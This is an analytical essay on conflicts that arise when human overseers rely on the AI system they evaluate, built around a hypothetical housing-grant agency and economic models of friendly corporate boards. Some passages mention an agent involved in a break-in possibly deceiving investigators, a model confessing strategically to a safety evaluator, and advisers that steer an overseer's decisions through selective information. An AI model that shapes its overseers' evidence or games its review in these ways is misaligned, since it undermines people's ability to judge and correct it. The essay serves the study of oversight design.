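# When Overseers Take Advice from the AI System They Must Evaluate

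## The overseer who consults the system it must judge

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person or body monitors the system and can intervene when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Overseers increasingly use AI in this work, sometimes the very system they are judging. They then need the system's help but must also be ready to rule against it. Economists have studied a similar conflict in company boards, which advise chief executives and can also overrule them.

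An imaginary public agency will serve as the example throughout. It has given an AI system authority to run a housing-grant programme. The system reads applications, decides them and pays out the money. Once a year the agency must renew that authority, narrow it or end it. Three members of staff have six weeks for the review. They ask the same system to summarise the year's performance data, draft the review and answer questions that come up, such as why refusals rose in one district in March. The staff correct the draft and the head of the agency signs it. Nobody has told the system to argue for its own renewal, and nobody involved is acting improperly.

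### Advising and monitoring

An overseer, here the agency, is the person or body that evaluates an AI system and can restrict, renew or withdraw its authority. The evaluated system is the AI system being judged, including other copies of the same model. Staff who open a separate account for their drafting are still consulting the evaluated system, because the second copy had the same training and probably has the same blind spots.

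*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the overseer's work into monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means observing the system's behaviour and comparing it with benchmarks such as performance thresholds or legal standards, and intervening means acting when monitoring reveals a risk. The economics paper *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) uses "monitoring" more broadly, to mean that a board takes an active part in decisions, withholds approval and insists on change. The broader sense is the useful one here, because an overseer who watches closely but would never act poses no threat to anyone.

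Advising means supplying information, analysis or a recommendation to someone who makes the decision. A company's board advises the chief executive, who supplies the facts the board needs to give useful advice. In the agency, by contrast, the party being judged advises the judge. Both cases involve what might be called a dual role, in which one party exchanges advice with another and also judges it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use the same phrase for a person who wants an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps of a task by itself) to finish a job and must also approve its steps. Dual roles also arise in ordinary organisations. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool, overrides its errors and reports the pattern of errors to others, which makes her both user and overseer.

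### Why overseers ask the system at all

Overseers consult the system they must judge mostly because there is too much to read. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that oversight is hard to make effective when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, and harder still when several of them interact. According to Mitchell and colleagues, a conscientious supervisor would have to follow the agent's written reasoning, tool choices, plans, and exchanges with other software, as well as the content it produces.

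The agency faces a mild version of this. Suppose the system decided 200,000 applications last year and a clerk needs ten minutes to re-examine one. Re-examining them all would take about 33,000 hours. Three people working on nothing else for six weeks have fewer than 700 hours, enough for about 4,000 files, or 2 per cent. A random sample of that size is large enough to estimate how often the system errs overall, but it could easily miss a fault that affects only one district or one kind of family. So the staff ask the system where to look for such faults.

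Real evaluators have done the same under pressure. Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for that model's own tests. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), outside researchers investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the break-in, and could not confirm that it had not deceived them.

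Reviewers may also consult the system because they lack expertise. They know housing law, but may not know how to query a large database or what mistakes a language model tends to make. Gaube and colleagues count knowledge of model behaviour and error modes among the skills that oversight increasingly demands. Outside help is hard to find because nobody in the supply chain has all the relevant knowledge. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which the developer knows the model's limitations but not how people will use it, while the user knows the use but may not know about failures that someone earlier in the chain has already identified. It is easier to ask the system, which is on every desk and answers at once.

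Some facts are also available only from the system, or seem to be. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an aim called informed oversight, under which the overseer should have the information the system has about its own output. If the system proposes a plan with harmful side effects, the overseer can ask it to describe them, but the answer may be dishonest. The agency's question about refusals in March is about facts of this kind, because no clerk made those decisions or remembers the reasons for them.

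Questioning an AI system has limits even when the system conceals nothing. A language model will produce a plausible explanation of its reasoning on request, but Reed and colleagues warn that the explanation need not be true. The system also lacks some facts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of a system that designs a new compound that turns out to be destructive. The reason for the harm lies in the environment, so questioning the system would not reveal it.

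### Disclosure, dependence and belief

Consulting the system can distort the overseer's judgement through three channels.

The disclosure channel is leniency that the overseer grants to obtain candid information. If the agency suspects that the system reports its mistakes less fully when those reports count against renewal, it might promise to leave self-reported mistakes out of the review. This can be a reasonable bargain. In Adams and Ferreira's model, shareholders sometimes do best with a board that monitors less, because the chief executive then tells it more. That model is about chief executives, though, and an AI system's candour may not work the same way.

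In the dependence channel, the overseer is lenient because sanctioning the system would deprive the overseer of its adviser. If the agency ends the system's authority, it may immediately lose the tool its staff use to read data and write reports. Gaube and colleagues recognise that effort, economic cost and reputational damage help determine whether an intervention is feasible. They also list technological dependencies among an overseer's constraints, but do not single out the loss of an adviser. Company boards are a closer parallel. Adams and Ferreira assume that directors whose careers depend on the chief executive have more to lose by monitoring him.

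In the belief channel, overseers make errors because their evidence has passed through the system they are judging. These errors do not involve leniency, since staff may intend to be strict but be strict about the wrong things. Mitchell and colleagues point to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong, and to anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The AI Act wording quoted in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) calls for overseers to remain aware that they may over-rely on a system's output, particularly when it supplies information or recommendations for human decisions.

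These can look like one problem of excessive closeness. Changing the agency one feature at a time shows otherwise.

Make the system perfectly honest. It answers every question truthfully and volunteers its mistakes, whatever the agency means to do with them. The disclosure channel closes, since leniency no longer buys anything. Dependence stays where it was, and may well get worse, because an honest adviser is worth more than a shifty one and costs more to lose. Picture the third annual review. The draft, which the system wrote, states plainly that refusals in rural districts broke the programme's rules. The head of the agency reads it, asks who will prepare next month's report to the ministry if the authority lapses, and renews with a warning. Every fact was in front of her. (If she could take the grants away from the system and keep a copy of it for the office work, the sanction would cost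 her much less. But having found the model unfit to decide grants, she might struggle to justify using it to review them.)

Suppose a fully independent panel of retired judges takes over the review. None of them uses the system, and they would readily end its authority, but they work from a file that the system compiled. It shows that officials overturned 3,000 of the 200,000 decisions on appeal, or 1.5 per cent. That figure is correct, but it leaves out everyone who was wrongly refused and never appealed. A panel that starts from it will spend its time on whether 1.5 per cent is tolerable, when the better question is how many wrong decisions nobody contested. This can happen without any deception by the system, because any summary must select figures, and the judges' independence gives them no reason to look for others.

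The agency can also depend on the system for disclosure alone. If it had another supplier for its office work and statisticians who started from the raw records, it would no longer need the system as an assistant, and its figures would no longer pass through the system. But the records may not show what the system took into account when it refused an application. If the system revealed less about that as reviews grew stricter, the agency would still have a reason to review gently.

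### Why this is neither ignorance nor bribery

Overseers can fail for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on earlier work to list four things an effective overseer needs: causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise and reduce a risk), self-control (not being exhausted or drunk, for example) and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly). An overseer who lacks only expertise has too little epistemic access, and training or better colleagues can supply what is missing.

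Dependence affects an overseer's intentions rather than their knowledge. The head of the agency understood the draft fully. With disclosure, even an overseer with every skill and the best motives can choose to be lenient in order to learn more. Belief does concern knowledge, but knowing a subject gives incomplete protection. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which expert users also over-rely on AI, especially slightly outside their expertise, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

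Over the years this distinction may blur, because the dual role can itself erode the reviewer's expertise. Mitchell and colleagues revive what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a system can do, the more the operator's skills decay, leaving her least prepared when she has to take over. Their position paper gathers other people's studies and describes some of the evidence on AI agents as still emerging. If they are right, a reviewer who has let the system write every query for four years will find it hard to work without it and hard to notice when a query is wrong.

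Bribery also differs in that a bribe is a payment for a verdict, and institutions have long-standing defences against payments. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says evaluators should disclose and manage their conflicts of interest and avoid rewards that depend on the outcome of the assessment. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says that disclosure and recusal (stepping aside from a case) can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain.

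The agency's staff benefit from the system's daily help, which they keep only if they renew it. That help acts like a reward contingent on the outcome, although nobody designed it as one or offered it, and each reviewer could truthfully declare that she has no financial interest in the result. Recusal would do little good if the whole office works with the system, because whoever takes over the file would use it too. Rules about rewards also don't cover the belief channel, which involves no reward.

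### What kinds of evidence there are

No published study appears to apply the board model to the overseers of AI systems, so applying it to them requires inference. There are four kinds of evidence, and each can settle a different question.

Theory can show that a conflict arises even when everyone behaves sensibly, and under which conditions. Adams and Ferreira derive their result from stated assumptions, including that the chief executive values control for its own sake and that the board depends on him for information. Anyone who wants to apply the result elsewhere can check whether those assumptions hold. A model cannot show how often the conflict occurs or how much it matters, and Adams and Ferreira concede that a central implication of theirs, about how far managers share information with their boards, would be difficult to test. Researchers can in principle examine how board independence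 and the intensity of monitoring vary with the benefits that chief executives draw from control, but Adams and Ferreira urge care even there, because those benefits may themselves depend on the board.

Field data on boards and auditors are valuable because they cover real decisions with money at stake. But companies don't choose their boards at random, which makes the data harder to interpret. If companies with friendly boards have poor results, the friendliness may have caused the results, or a troubled history may have led to both.

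Experiments can avoid this problem by assigning people at random. A researcher can show an AI system's answer to half the participants before they form a view and to the other half afterwards, and attribute the difference in their judgements to the order. This design works well for studying the belief channel but less well for studying dependence, because a participant who will never see the adviser again after an hour has little to lose by giving it a low rating.

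Developers' reports describe the conflict as it now occurs inside organisations that both build and test AI systems. The reports can establish that a practice exists and what the developer thought of the risk. They rarely let readers compare an evaluation's findings with what it would have found without the model's help, and developers have a stake in how their reports read.

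## The friendly-board model and what it proves

The theory behind the disclosure channel comes from Adams and Ferreira, who published it in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007. Their 2005 working paper contains all the proofs. Earlier theorists had often attributed passive boards to the chief executive's power. In 1998, Warther modelled managers who can remove directors, and Hermalin and Weisbach modelled managers who influence who becomes a director. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the owners choose the board freely and may still prefer a mild one to a tough one.

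### The players and the order of moves

A company must choose one project from a set, each represented by a number. For example, the company might be launching a product, and the number might be the share of production it hands to outside suppliers. One share, ε (epsilon), is best for the owners. Any other share lowers their payoff by the square of its distance from ε, so choosing 0.5 when 0.7 is best lowers it by 0.04.

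The chief executive prefers a share that is lower than ε by g, his bias, perhaps because he enjoys running factories. He also receives a private benefit b if he makes the choice himself, whatever he chooses. For Adams and Ferreira, this benefit includes the satisfaction of being in charge, the respect of subordinates and his standing with other employers.

Nobody knows ε at the start. The directors have time to study only one product, so they must know which one the company can really launch. If they study that one, their experience elsewhere lets them work out ε exactly; otherwise they learn nothing useful. The chief executive always knows which product it is. With probability c, the information gap, only he knows. With probability 1 − c, the board knows too, without his help.

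The moves come in this order:

1. The owners appoint the chief executive and a board with independence I, a number between 0 and 1.
2. If the board does not know which product is feasible, the chief executive decides whether to tell it. He can keep quiet, but the model gives him no way to lie.
3. The board studies the product and decides how hard to monitor. Its effort, π, is the probability that it will take the decision out of his hands. That effort costs the directors π²/(2I).
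4. With probability π the board imposes its own choice. Otherwise the chief executive listens to the board's advice and makes the choice himself.

The cost of crossing the chief executive is divided by I, so it is half as large for a director with I = 1 as for one with I = 0.5. The owners cannot order the board to monitor with a given effort, because nobody can verify effort, but they can choose who sits on the board. Boards change slowly, so a chief executive who sees a mild board in place can rely on its staying mild for a while.

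### Why the board's advice is never exact

Suppose the board has found ε but the chief executive has kept control. He will subtract g from whatever he believes ε to be, so the board has a reason to report a figure higher than the true one. He expects this and discounts what he hears, so exact figures soon become uninformative. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that a speaker in this position can credibly give a range that contains the true value, but not the exact value.

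The number of ranges, N, is the smallest whole number that is at least

−1/2 + 1/2 × √(1 + 2/g).

A smaller bias therefore allows more precise advice. The same mathematics also allows vaguer advice, including advice that conveys nothing. Adams and Ferreira follow the usual practice of assuming the most informative advice that the bias allows.

Let S be the uncertainty about ε without informed advice. Someone who knows only that ε lies between 0 and 1 does best to guess 0.5, and the expected squared error of that guess is 1/12, or about 0.083. Let s be the uncertainty left after the board has given its advice:

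s = 1/(12N²) + g²(N² − 1)/3.

With g = 0.05, the expression for N is 2.70, so there are three ranges. The board can say that the best share is below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47. The ranges widen towards the top because the board would like to exaggerate upwards. This crude advice still cuts the uncertainty by about four-fifths, from 0.0833 to 0.0159.

Both sides gain from the improvement, S − s. The chief executive can aim more accurately at the share he wants, and the owners lose less from his ignorance, though they still lose from his bias.

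### An informed board monitors more

The rest of the model unravels from the last move backwards. An informed board that takes control chooses ε, and the owners lose nothing. If the chief executive keeps control, they lose s + g² on average, with s coming from the imprecise advice and g² from his bias. The board weighs that loss against the cost of its own effort and chooses π to minimise

(1 − π)(s + g²) + π²/(2I).

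Setting the derivative to zero gives π = I(s + g²).

An uninformed board has less to gain from taking control. If it does, it can only guess 0.5, and the owners lose S. If the chief executive keeps control, he has no useful advice to act on, so the owners lose S + g². Taking control therefore saves only g², and the same calculation gives π = I g². At the same level of independence, an informed board monitors more than an uninformed one by I × s.

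This runs against a common reading of the theory, in which advising makes a board lax because directors who work closely with a chief executive stop checking him. Nothing of that kind happens in the model. *Is a friendly board a better board?*, a plain-language account from 2006, quotes Adams on the point: *Is a friendly board a better board?* (2006) has her explaining that shared information also lets the board monitor the chief executive more closely. He foresees this, which is why he hesitates to share. The leniency comes earlier, when the owners choose the directors, and it is the price they pay beforehand for his candour. (The advice itself runs from the board to the chief executive, the reverse of the housing agency's case.)

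The extra monitoring, I × s, exists only because the advice is imperfect. If the board could convey ε exactly, s would be zero, informed and uninformed boards would monitor equally, and the chief executive would lose nothing by talking. Adams and Ferreira note that the imprecision need not come from strategic exaggeration, since an honest message that the listener misreads has much the same effect. But without some imprecision, the owners would have no reason to offer him leniency in exchange for candour.

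### When the chief executive talks

Before he decides, the chief executive compares two prospects. If he shares what he knows, the board will overrule him with probability I(s + g²), and he will then suffer g² because the project is not the one he wanted. Otherwise he keeps control, bears the uncertainty s and enjoys b. If he stays silent, the board will overrule him less often, with probability I g², but whoever makes the decision will make it with uncertainty S. Subtracting the second prospect from the first, he shares if

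S − s + I s(s − b) ≥ 0.

The gain from better advice is S − s. The loss is I s × b, the extra chance of losing control multiplied by what control is worth to him. The small remaining term, I s × s, is also a gain, because if the board is going to overrule him, he would rather it be well informed.

When b is no greater than s, he always talks. When b is greater, rearranging the condition gives a cut-off for independence:

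I' = (S − s)/(s(b − s)).

The CEO tells a board everything if its independence is at or below I', and nothing if it is above. The information gap c does not appear in the formula for I'. It affects how much the owners lose from his silence, but not his decision, because he decides only when he alone has the facts, and how often that happens makes no difference to him.

If I' is 1 or more, the owners can appoint a fully independent board and still hear everything, which is their best possible outcome. If I' is below 1, they can either set independence at exactly I' and keep his candour, or set it at 1 and give up his candour. Setting it below I' would weaken monitoring without gaining any information. He stops being candid once independence exceeds I', so at that point the owners may as well make the board fully independent.

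Adams and Ferreira assume that contracts which force the chief executive to disclose information are not worthwhile. In their model he is always informed, so silence would prove concealment and the board could punish it. They defend the assumption by arguing that part-time directors may not know what information they need, and that a real chief executive may sometimes have nothing to report, in which case a penalty would punish someone who had hidden nothing. They do not include these possibilities in the formal model. The assumption is important because an overseer who can detect concealment has much less reason to offer leniency in exchange for candour.

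### A worked case

If g = 0.05, b = 8 and c = 0.5, then S − s is 0.0674 and s(b − s) is 0.1272, so I' is 0.53. The chief executive will talk to a board that is a little over half independent, but not to a stricter one. The table below shows the owners' expected loss under each arrangement. The first row is an ideal that the owners cannot reach here, because the chief executive would not talk to such a board.

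| Arrangement | Who has the facts | Chance that the board takes control | Owners' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent sole board, if he told it everything | The board, always | 1.84% | 0.01809 |
| Friendly sole board, I = 0.53 | The board, always | 0.98% | 0.01825 |
| Dual board | The adviser always, the monitor half the time | 0.92% | 0.01826 |
| Fully independent sole board, when he stays silent | The board, half the time | 1.05% | 0.05196 |

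The owners lose almost three times as much with the strict board that hears nothing as with the friendly one, although the strict board monitors slightly more. Nearly all of the difference comes from lost advice. Half the time the board cannot help the chief executive, and the owners lose S − s each time, which adds 0.0337 to their average loss. Monitoring hardly matters by comparison. A board that heard everything but never monitored would leave the owners with a loss of 0.0184, only about 1 per cent more than with the friendly board. In this case, leniency helps the owners almost entirely by improving the chief executive's decisions rather than his supervision.

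A private benefit of b = 8 looks far too large beside losses of a few hundredths, since it means that the chief executive values control about a hundred times as much as removing all uncertainty about the project. The benefit has to be this large because boards in the model so rarely take control from him. At I = 0.53, sharing his information raises his chance of losing control from 0.13 to 0.98 per cent, and only someone very attached to control would keep quiet to avoid that. For any b up to about 4.25, he would share his information even with a fully independent board.

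These magnitudes come from the cost formula π²/(2I), which Adams and Ferreira chose for simplicity. If monitoring cost a fiftieth as much, an informed and fully independent board would take control 92 per cent of the time, and the chief executive would stop talking to it once b passed about 0.10. The reasoning is the same at either cost, so the model can establish that a friendly board is sometimes the owners' best choice, but its numbers don't show how lenient a real board should be.

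Adams and Ferreira also prove that, once c is above a certain level, the owners do at least as well with a friendly board as with a strict sole board that hears nothing. With g = 0.05, that level is only about 0.005. So if the chief executive alone holds the facts in more than about one case in 200, a friendly board is worth having for the sake of his candour, however much he loves control.

Below that level, the owners choose full independence when b is small, because he talks anyway. As b rises, they have to appoint milder and milder boards to keep him talking. Eventually the board would have to be too mild for his candour to be worth it, so they go back to a fully independent board that hears nothing from him. Researchers would look for this fall and rebound in board independence in company data.

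### Two boards instead of one

In some countries, a management board advises the chief executive and a separate supervisory board monitors him. Of the 40 countries that Adams and Ferreira classify, 16 (including Germany and China) had dual boards of this kind, 20 had sole boards and 4 had a mixture. The model assumes that the management board passes on nothing it hears to the supervisory board. If the two shared everything, they would amount to a sole board.

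When one board advises and another supervises, the chief executive is again candid with his adviser. The management board cannot take the decision away from him, so he gains S − s by telling it what he knows and risks nothing. He withholds what he knows from the supervisory board whenever b is greater than s, however mild its members are. The owners therefore have no reason to choose mild supervisors and should make them fully independent.

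The drawback is that the monitor lacks the facts with probability c, and then it does not intervene at all. An uninformed sole board would still monitor a little, because the chief executive is then as ignorant as the board. But when a supervisory board is uninformed, the chief executive has still had good advice from somebody else. If the board took over, it would replace his decision, which has an expected loss of 0.018 in the worked case, with its own guess, which has an expected loss of 0.083.

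Supervisors who do have the facts monitor with effort s + g², so the average effort under a dual board is (1 − c)(s + g²). Under a friendly sole board it is I'(s + g²). The quality of the advice is the same in both, and whichever arrangement monitors more is better for the owners. The dual board therefore does at least as well when

1 − c ≥ I'.

In the worked case, 1 − c is 0.50 and I' is 0.53, so the friendly board does slightly better than the dual board. If c falls to 0.4, the supervisors have the facts 60 per cent of the time and the dual board does better. The dual board also does better if c stays at 0.5 and b rises to about 8.5, because a chief executive who cares that much about control will talk only to a very mild sole board. The dual board always does better than a strict sole board that hears nothing, because it preserves the advice.

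The theorem thus supports splitting the roles only conditionally. A split works well if the monitor can get information on its own, and badly if the monitor depended on what the chief executive used to tell the adviser. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American law, requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial statements. Adams and Ferreira expect rules of this kind to narrow the information gap. A smaller c raises 1 − c and leaves I' unchanged, so in their model better independent information strengthens the case for separation. They also warn that making boards more independent will not improve governance unless the boards gain better access to information.

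Adams and Ferreira prove the dual-board theorem only for chief executives with a fairly small bias, a group that includes the one in the worked case. An uninformed supervisor stays out only if s + g² is smaller than S. To ensure this, they limit g to 1/12 or less. They treat this limit as equivalent to advice being informative, but their own formula for N allows informative advice for any g below 1/4. At g = 0.2, for instance, the advice still helps, but s + g² is about 0.101, which is larger than S, so an uninformed supervisor would do better to step in and guess.

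### Directors who share the chief executive's tastes

So far, a friendly director has been one who dislikes confrontation but would choose the project best for the owners if necessary. Directors can also be friendly by wanting what the chief executive wants. In an extension of the model, Adams and Ferreira give the board its own bias, between zero and g.

A board that shares the CEO's bias gives better advice, because directors who want nearly what he wants have little reason to exaggerate. But it is worse at monitoring him. Its directors make less effort to take control, and when they succeed they choose a project that is not quite the best one for the owners. The owners have to weigh better advice against weaker monitoring, and Adams and Ferreira argue that the best sole board will often have some bias.

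In the worked case, a sole board that fully shared the chief executive's bias would tell him ε exactly and never interfere. He would choose ε − g, and the owners would lose g², or 0.0025, about a seventh of what they lose with the friendly board in the table. Most of the loss in that table arises because advice is blurred when the people giving and receiving it want slightly different things. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to use the model to argue for vigilance, because with a bias this small and advice this valuable, the owners do very well with a board that never overrules him.

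A dual system lets the owners choose members whose preferences suit each board's job. The management board, which advises, should share all of the chief executive's bias so that it has no motive to distort its advice. The supervisory board, which monitors, should share none of it, so that it has no sympathy with the preference it is meant to check. The supervisory board may still lack the information it needs, so the owners have to compare how each arrangement affects monitoring.

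### Powerful executives who ask for more monitors

In the analysis so far, the chief executive dislikes monitoring or, at best, does not mind it. *Advising and Monitoring CEOs* (Baldenius, Melumad and Meng, 2010) describes a chief executive who may want more monitoring than the owners do.

They define monitoring differently from Adams and Ferreira, in whose model a board monitors by trying to take the decision away. In their model, some directors are monitors, who try to uncover what the chief executive already knows, and the others are advisers, who try to discover something relevant that nobody knows yet. The board has a fixed size, so every extra monitor means one fewer adviser. The chief executive is an empire-builder who wants to invest more than is good for the owners. Before anyone learns anything, the board decides whether to keep the investment decision or delegate it to him. If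 he has the decision but the monitors uncover his information, he cannot overinvest, because the board would veto it.

A chief executive who can pick the directors himself avoids monitors when his bias is small. The board will delegate to him anyway, and fewer monitors leave him freer to invest as he likes.

At a somewhat larger bias, the board would rather keep the decision, because it can then use its advisers' discoveries in full, whereas a chief executive who decides will hear only a less precise version of them. A board full of monitors is less likely to discover anything new, so it gives up less by delegating. The chief executive therefore fills the board with monitors, accepting closer scrutiny in return for making the decision himself. If his bias is very large, no mix of directors would delegate to him, so he wants the same board as the owners do.

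In a numerical illustration by Baldenius and colleagues, the share of monitors the owners want rises with the chief executive's bias until the bias reaches 0.17. At that point the board stops delegating, and the share drops abruptly because a board that decides for itself needs advisers. The share starts to rise again as the bias grows further.

A legal minimum number of monitors, which is how Baldenius and colleagues interpret Sarbanes-Oxley, can therefore help the owners only when a powerful chief executive's bias is small. When it is larger, he may already have appointed more monitors than the owners want, and a minimum that forces him to add more leaves them worse off. The published version, *Board composition and CEO power* (Baldenius, Melumad and Meng, 2014), says only that a powerful chief executive's influence may lead to a more monitor-heavy board. Even so, the argument weakens the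 inference that an executive who welcomes scrutiny is honest, because he may have realized that scrutiny harms him less than losing the decision would.

In the 2010 model, the chief executive can also widen the information gap, which Adams and Ferreira treat as fixed. He can pick a complex project that the board will struggle to understand and would rather leave to him. The owners can sometimes prevent this by appointing mostly advisers from the start, because such a board is more likely to insist on deciding for itself. But if he has a lot of room to add complexity, they may need more advisers than they would otherwise want. If they only slightly prefer to keep the decision, they do better to let him make it.

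### When someone has to find the facts first

Adams and Ferreira deliberately assume that the chief executive acquires information without effort. This lets them separate the question of whether he shares information with the board from the question of whether he tries to acquire it. Later theorists have studied the two questions together, and friendly boards look less attractive in their models.

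Baldenius, Meng and Qiu (2019) find a drawback to friendly directors, who have weaker incentives to gather information. An earlier version of the same work, *Biased Boards* (Baldenius, Meng and Qiu, 2016), concludes that the best board leans towards the chief executive, or is neutral, when he starts with a large information advantage and the board cannot bind itself in its dealings with him. If the board can bind itself, the best one leans against him or is neutral. This fits the original model, in which owners use a friendly board as a substitute for a promise. If the chief executive can believe the board's promises, the board does not need to be friendly.

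Pay is another possible substitute. Adams and Ferreira set it aside by assuming that incentive pay has already had its full effect. Baldenius, Meng and Qiu (2024), summarising *Biased Boards*, argue that incentive pay also affects whether managers and directors share information. In this model, generous pay from a friendly board can be part of an efficient contract. The combination therefore does not by itself show capture, although critics often take it as a sign that the chief executive is exploiting the company.

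*How CEO-Friendly Should Boards With Limited Attention Be?* (Gregor and Michaeli, 2021) presents the most direct challenge. In its model, a chief executive needs the board's approval for a project and designs the study the board will rely on. He cannot falsify the result, but he can decide what the study will reveal and what it will leave unclear. The board can also do its own research, but this takes effort. Under these conditions, a less friendly board receives a more informative report.

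A simplified example, which leaves out the board's own research, shows why. Of 100 proposals, thirty would earn the owners 1 each, forty would lose them 1 each, and thirty would lose them a great deal. The chief executive wants everything except the last thirty. A board with exactly the owners' interests will approve any group of proposals whose average value is at least zero. He can therefore commission a study that identifies the thirty disasters and ten of the mildly bad proposals but does not distinguish the other thirty mildly bad ones from the good ones. The board approves all sixty, and the owners gain nothing. If a stricter board insists on an average of at least 0.5, he needs a more precise study that leaves only ten bad proposals mixed in with the thirty good ones. That board approves forty, and the owners gain 20.

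In the full model, the board's ability to investigate makes the chief executive's report even more precise. He would rather control what the directors learn, so he makes the report just precise enough that they see no point in doing their own research. The directors would look passive to an outsider because they never investigate, but the report would be less precise if they could not.

Owners can make a board only so hostile, because more hostile directors gain less from each project they approve and may prefer to serve on another board. Gregor and Michaeli also expect friendlier boards where research takes more effort, as it does for directors who sit on many boards or work in young industries with few sources of information.

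Much of the disagreement with Adams and Ferreira stems from different assumptions about what happens when the chief executive says nothing. In their model, he keeps the decision unless the board takes it from him, which it almost never does in the worked case. He therefore loses little by staying silent, so a tough board gets less information. In Gregor and Michaeli's model, he cannot go ahead without approval, and a board that doubts the project will refuse it or look into it. He can then lose the project by staying silent, so a tough board gets more information.

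The result also depends on the CEO being able to choose what the study reveals. Gregor and Michaeli (2025) say in the published version, *Board bias, information, and investment efficiency*, that he may have this choice when a project is novel, for example when it explores a new technology. If he does not, a tougher board cannot make him commission a more informative study, and this argument for an unfriendly board does not apply.

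## What carries over from chief executives to AI systems

The friendly-board result assumes a chief executive who gains from the board's advice, dislikes losing control and can safely withhold information. An AI system under review may meet none of these conditions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, proposed using the economics of incomplete contracts to think about misaligned AI. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to boards because it lists both management boards and checking a model's output as ways to monitor an agent. Listing them together does not establish a trade-off between candour and scrutiny, so anyone who applies the trade-off to AI has to check its assumptions one at a time.

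### Advice flows the other way

The chief executive shares facts with the board because he wants its advice in return. At the housing agency, the system gives the staff both facts and advice. The staff may tell it how to interpret an ambiguous rule, but otherwise they provide little that would help it decide an application.

This undoes more of the result than one might expect. Part of the chief executive's reason for talking is his gain from better advice, S − s, which is the same whatever board he faces. The rest is what he gains or loses from closer monitoring, and the board's independence multiplies all of that. Take away the gain from advice, and independence can change the size of what remains but not its sign. The system would tell any overseer everything if its private benefit of control, b, was small, and would tell any overseer nothing if b was large. Appointing a milder overseer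 would buy no candour. (The chief executive in Adams and Ferreira's model treats a supervisory board in just this way, because it has no advice to give him.)

A promise to ignore self-reported mistakes is different because it removes the penalty for disclosure. The board in the model cannot make that promise, since once it has the facts, it monitors as closely as serves its interests. An experiment in *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (2025) includes such a rule. One language model, acting as a safety evaluator, decides whether another is fit for release. The evaluator may approve a misaligned model that confesses, on the grounds that an honest confession shows the model is not fully misaligned. But a system that knew the rule could confess just to win approval.

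The reversal also means that the party under review is now the one with a reason to exaggerate. Crawford and Sobel's theory still applies, and it predicts that a biased system will give the overseer ranges instead of exact figures.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction on eight language models. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1 and was told that it would score best if the listener settled on a figure higher by a set bias, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.12. The theory allows at most seven ranges at the smallest bias and two at the largest. The models mostly stated the true number plus their bias. Their messages carried between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the theory allows, even when the instructions told them to maximise their own score. The reasoning models could play strategically when told how many ranges the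 theory predicts, naming a correct one in 20 to 99 per cent of messages, depending on the model and the bias.

This is encouraging, within limits. A constant exaggeration is harmless only if the listener can subtract it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues could subtract it because they fitted their simulated listener to the true numbers, which an overseer does not have. The bias also came from a line in the instructions, and a bias learned in training might not be as obvious.

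### Cheap talk or persuasion

Researchers disagree about whether Crawford and Sobel's theory is the right one for AI systems. It describes cheap talk, in which a speaker sees the facts and then chooses what to say. In Bayesian persuasion, a theory from 2011, the speaker commits beforehand to a rule about what to reveal, and the listener knows the rule. Hasani Balyani and colleagues prefer cheap talk because a language model cannot commit to a rule that outsiders can verify. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues for Bayesian persuasion on the grounds that training on human ratings gives a model a settled policy of producing text that people will believe.

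The choice matters because an adviser can persuade a listener without making the listener's judgments more accurate. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study a listener who must guess a series of yes-or-no facts and an AI adviser that does better the more often the listener guesses yes. Suppose the agency has to pass or fail ten districts, each with an independent 40 per cent chance of being well run. Without advice, the agency should fail all ten, and it will judge six correctly on average. The adviser's best rule is to recommend passing every well-run district and two-thirds of the badly run ones. Half of its recommendations are then correct, which is just enough for the agency to follow them. The agency now passes eight districts on average and still judges six correctly.

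If the facts are related to one another, the listener can gain something, but Yachbes and Tardos prove that the listener's score never rises by more than half. The overseer in their model also understands the adviser's rule perfectly, while a real overseer would be guessing at it.

Several advisers with different biases can do better. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a doctor who consults several AI systems, each of which favours one company's drugs. If some weighted average of the systems' aims matches the doctor's own, and a perfectly aligned adviser could lead her to the best treatment, then competition among the biased systems will also lead her to it. Copies of a single model would not meet the first condition. Neither would different models that all favoured keeping AI systems in charge, because no average of their aims would cancel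 that shared bias.

### Candour without a bargain

An agency may be able to get candour from an AI system without being lenient in return. Adams and Ferreira's part-time directors may not know what to ask for, but the agency can record what the system does. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) lists things that normally only an AI agent has access to: the text it is working from, its written reasoning, its intermediate results and its latent computation, meaning the numerical processing inside the model. Whoever runs the system can log all of these in readable form except the latent computation. So the information gap, c, which Adams and Ferreira take as given, is partly the agency's own choice.

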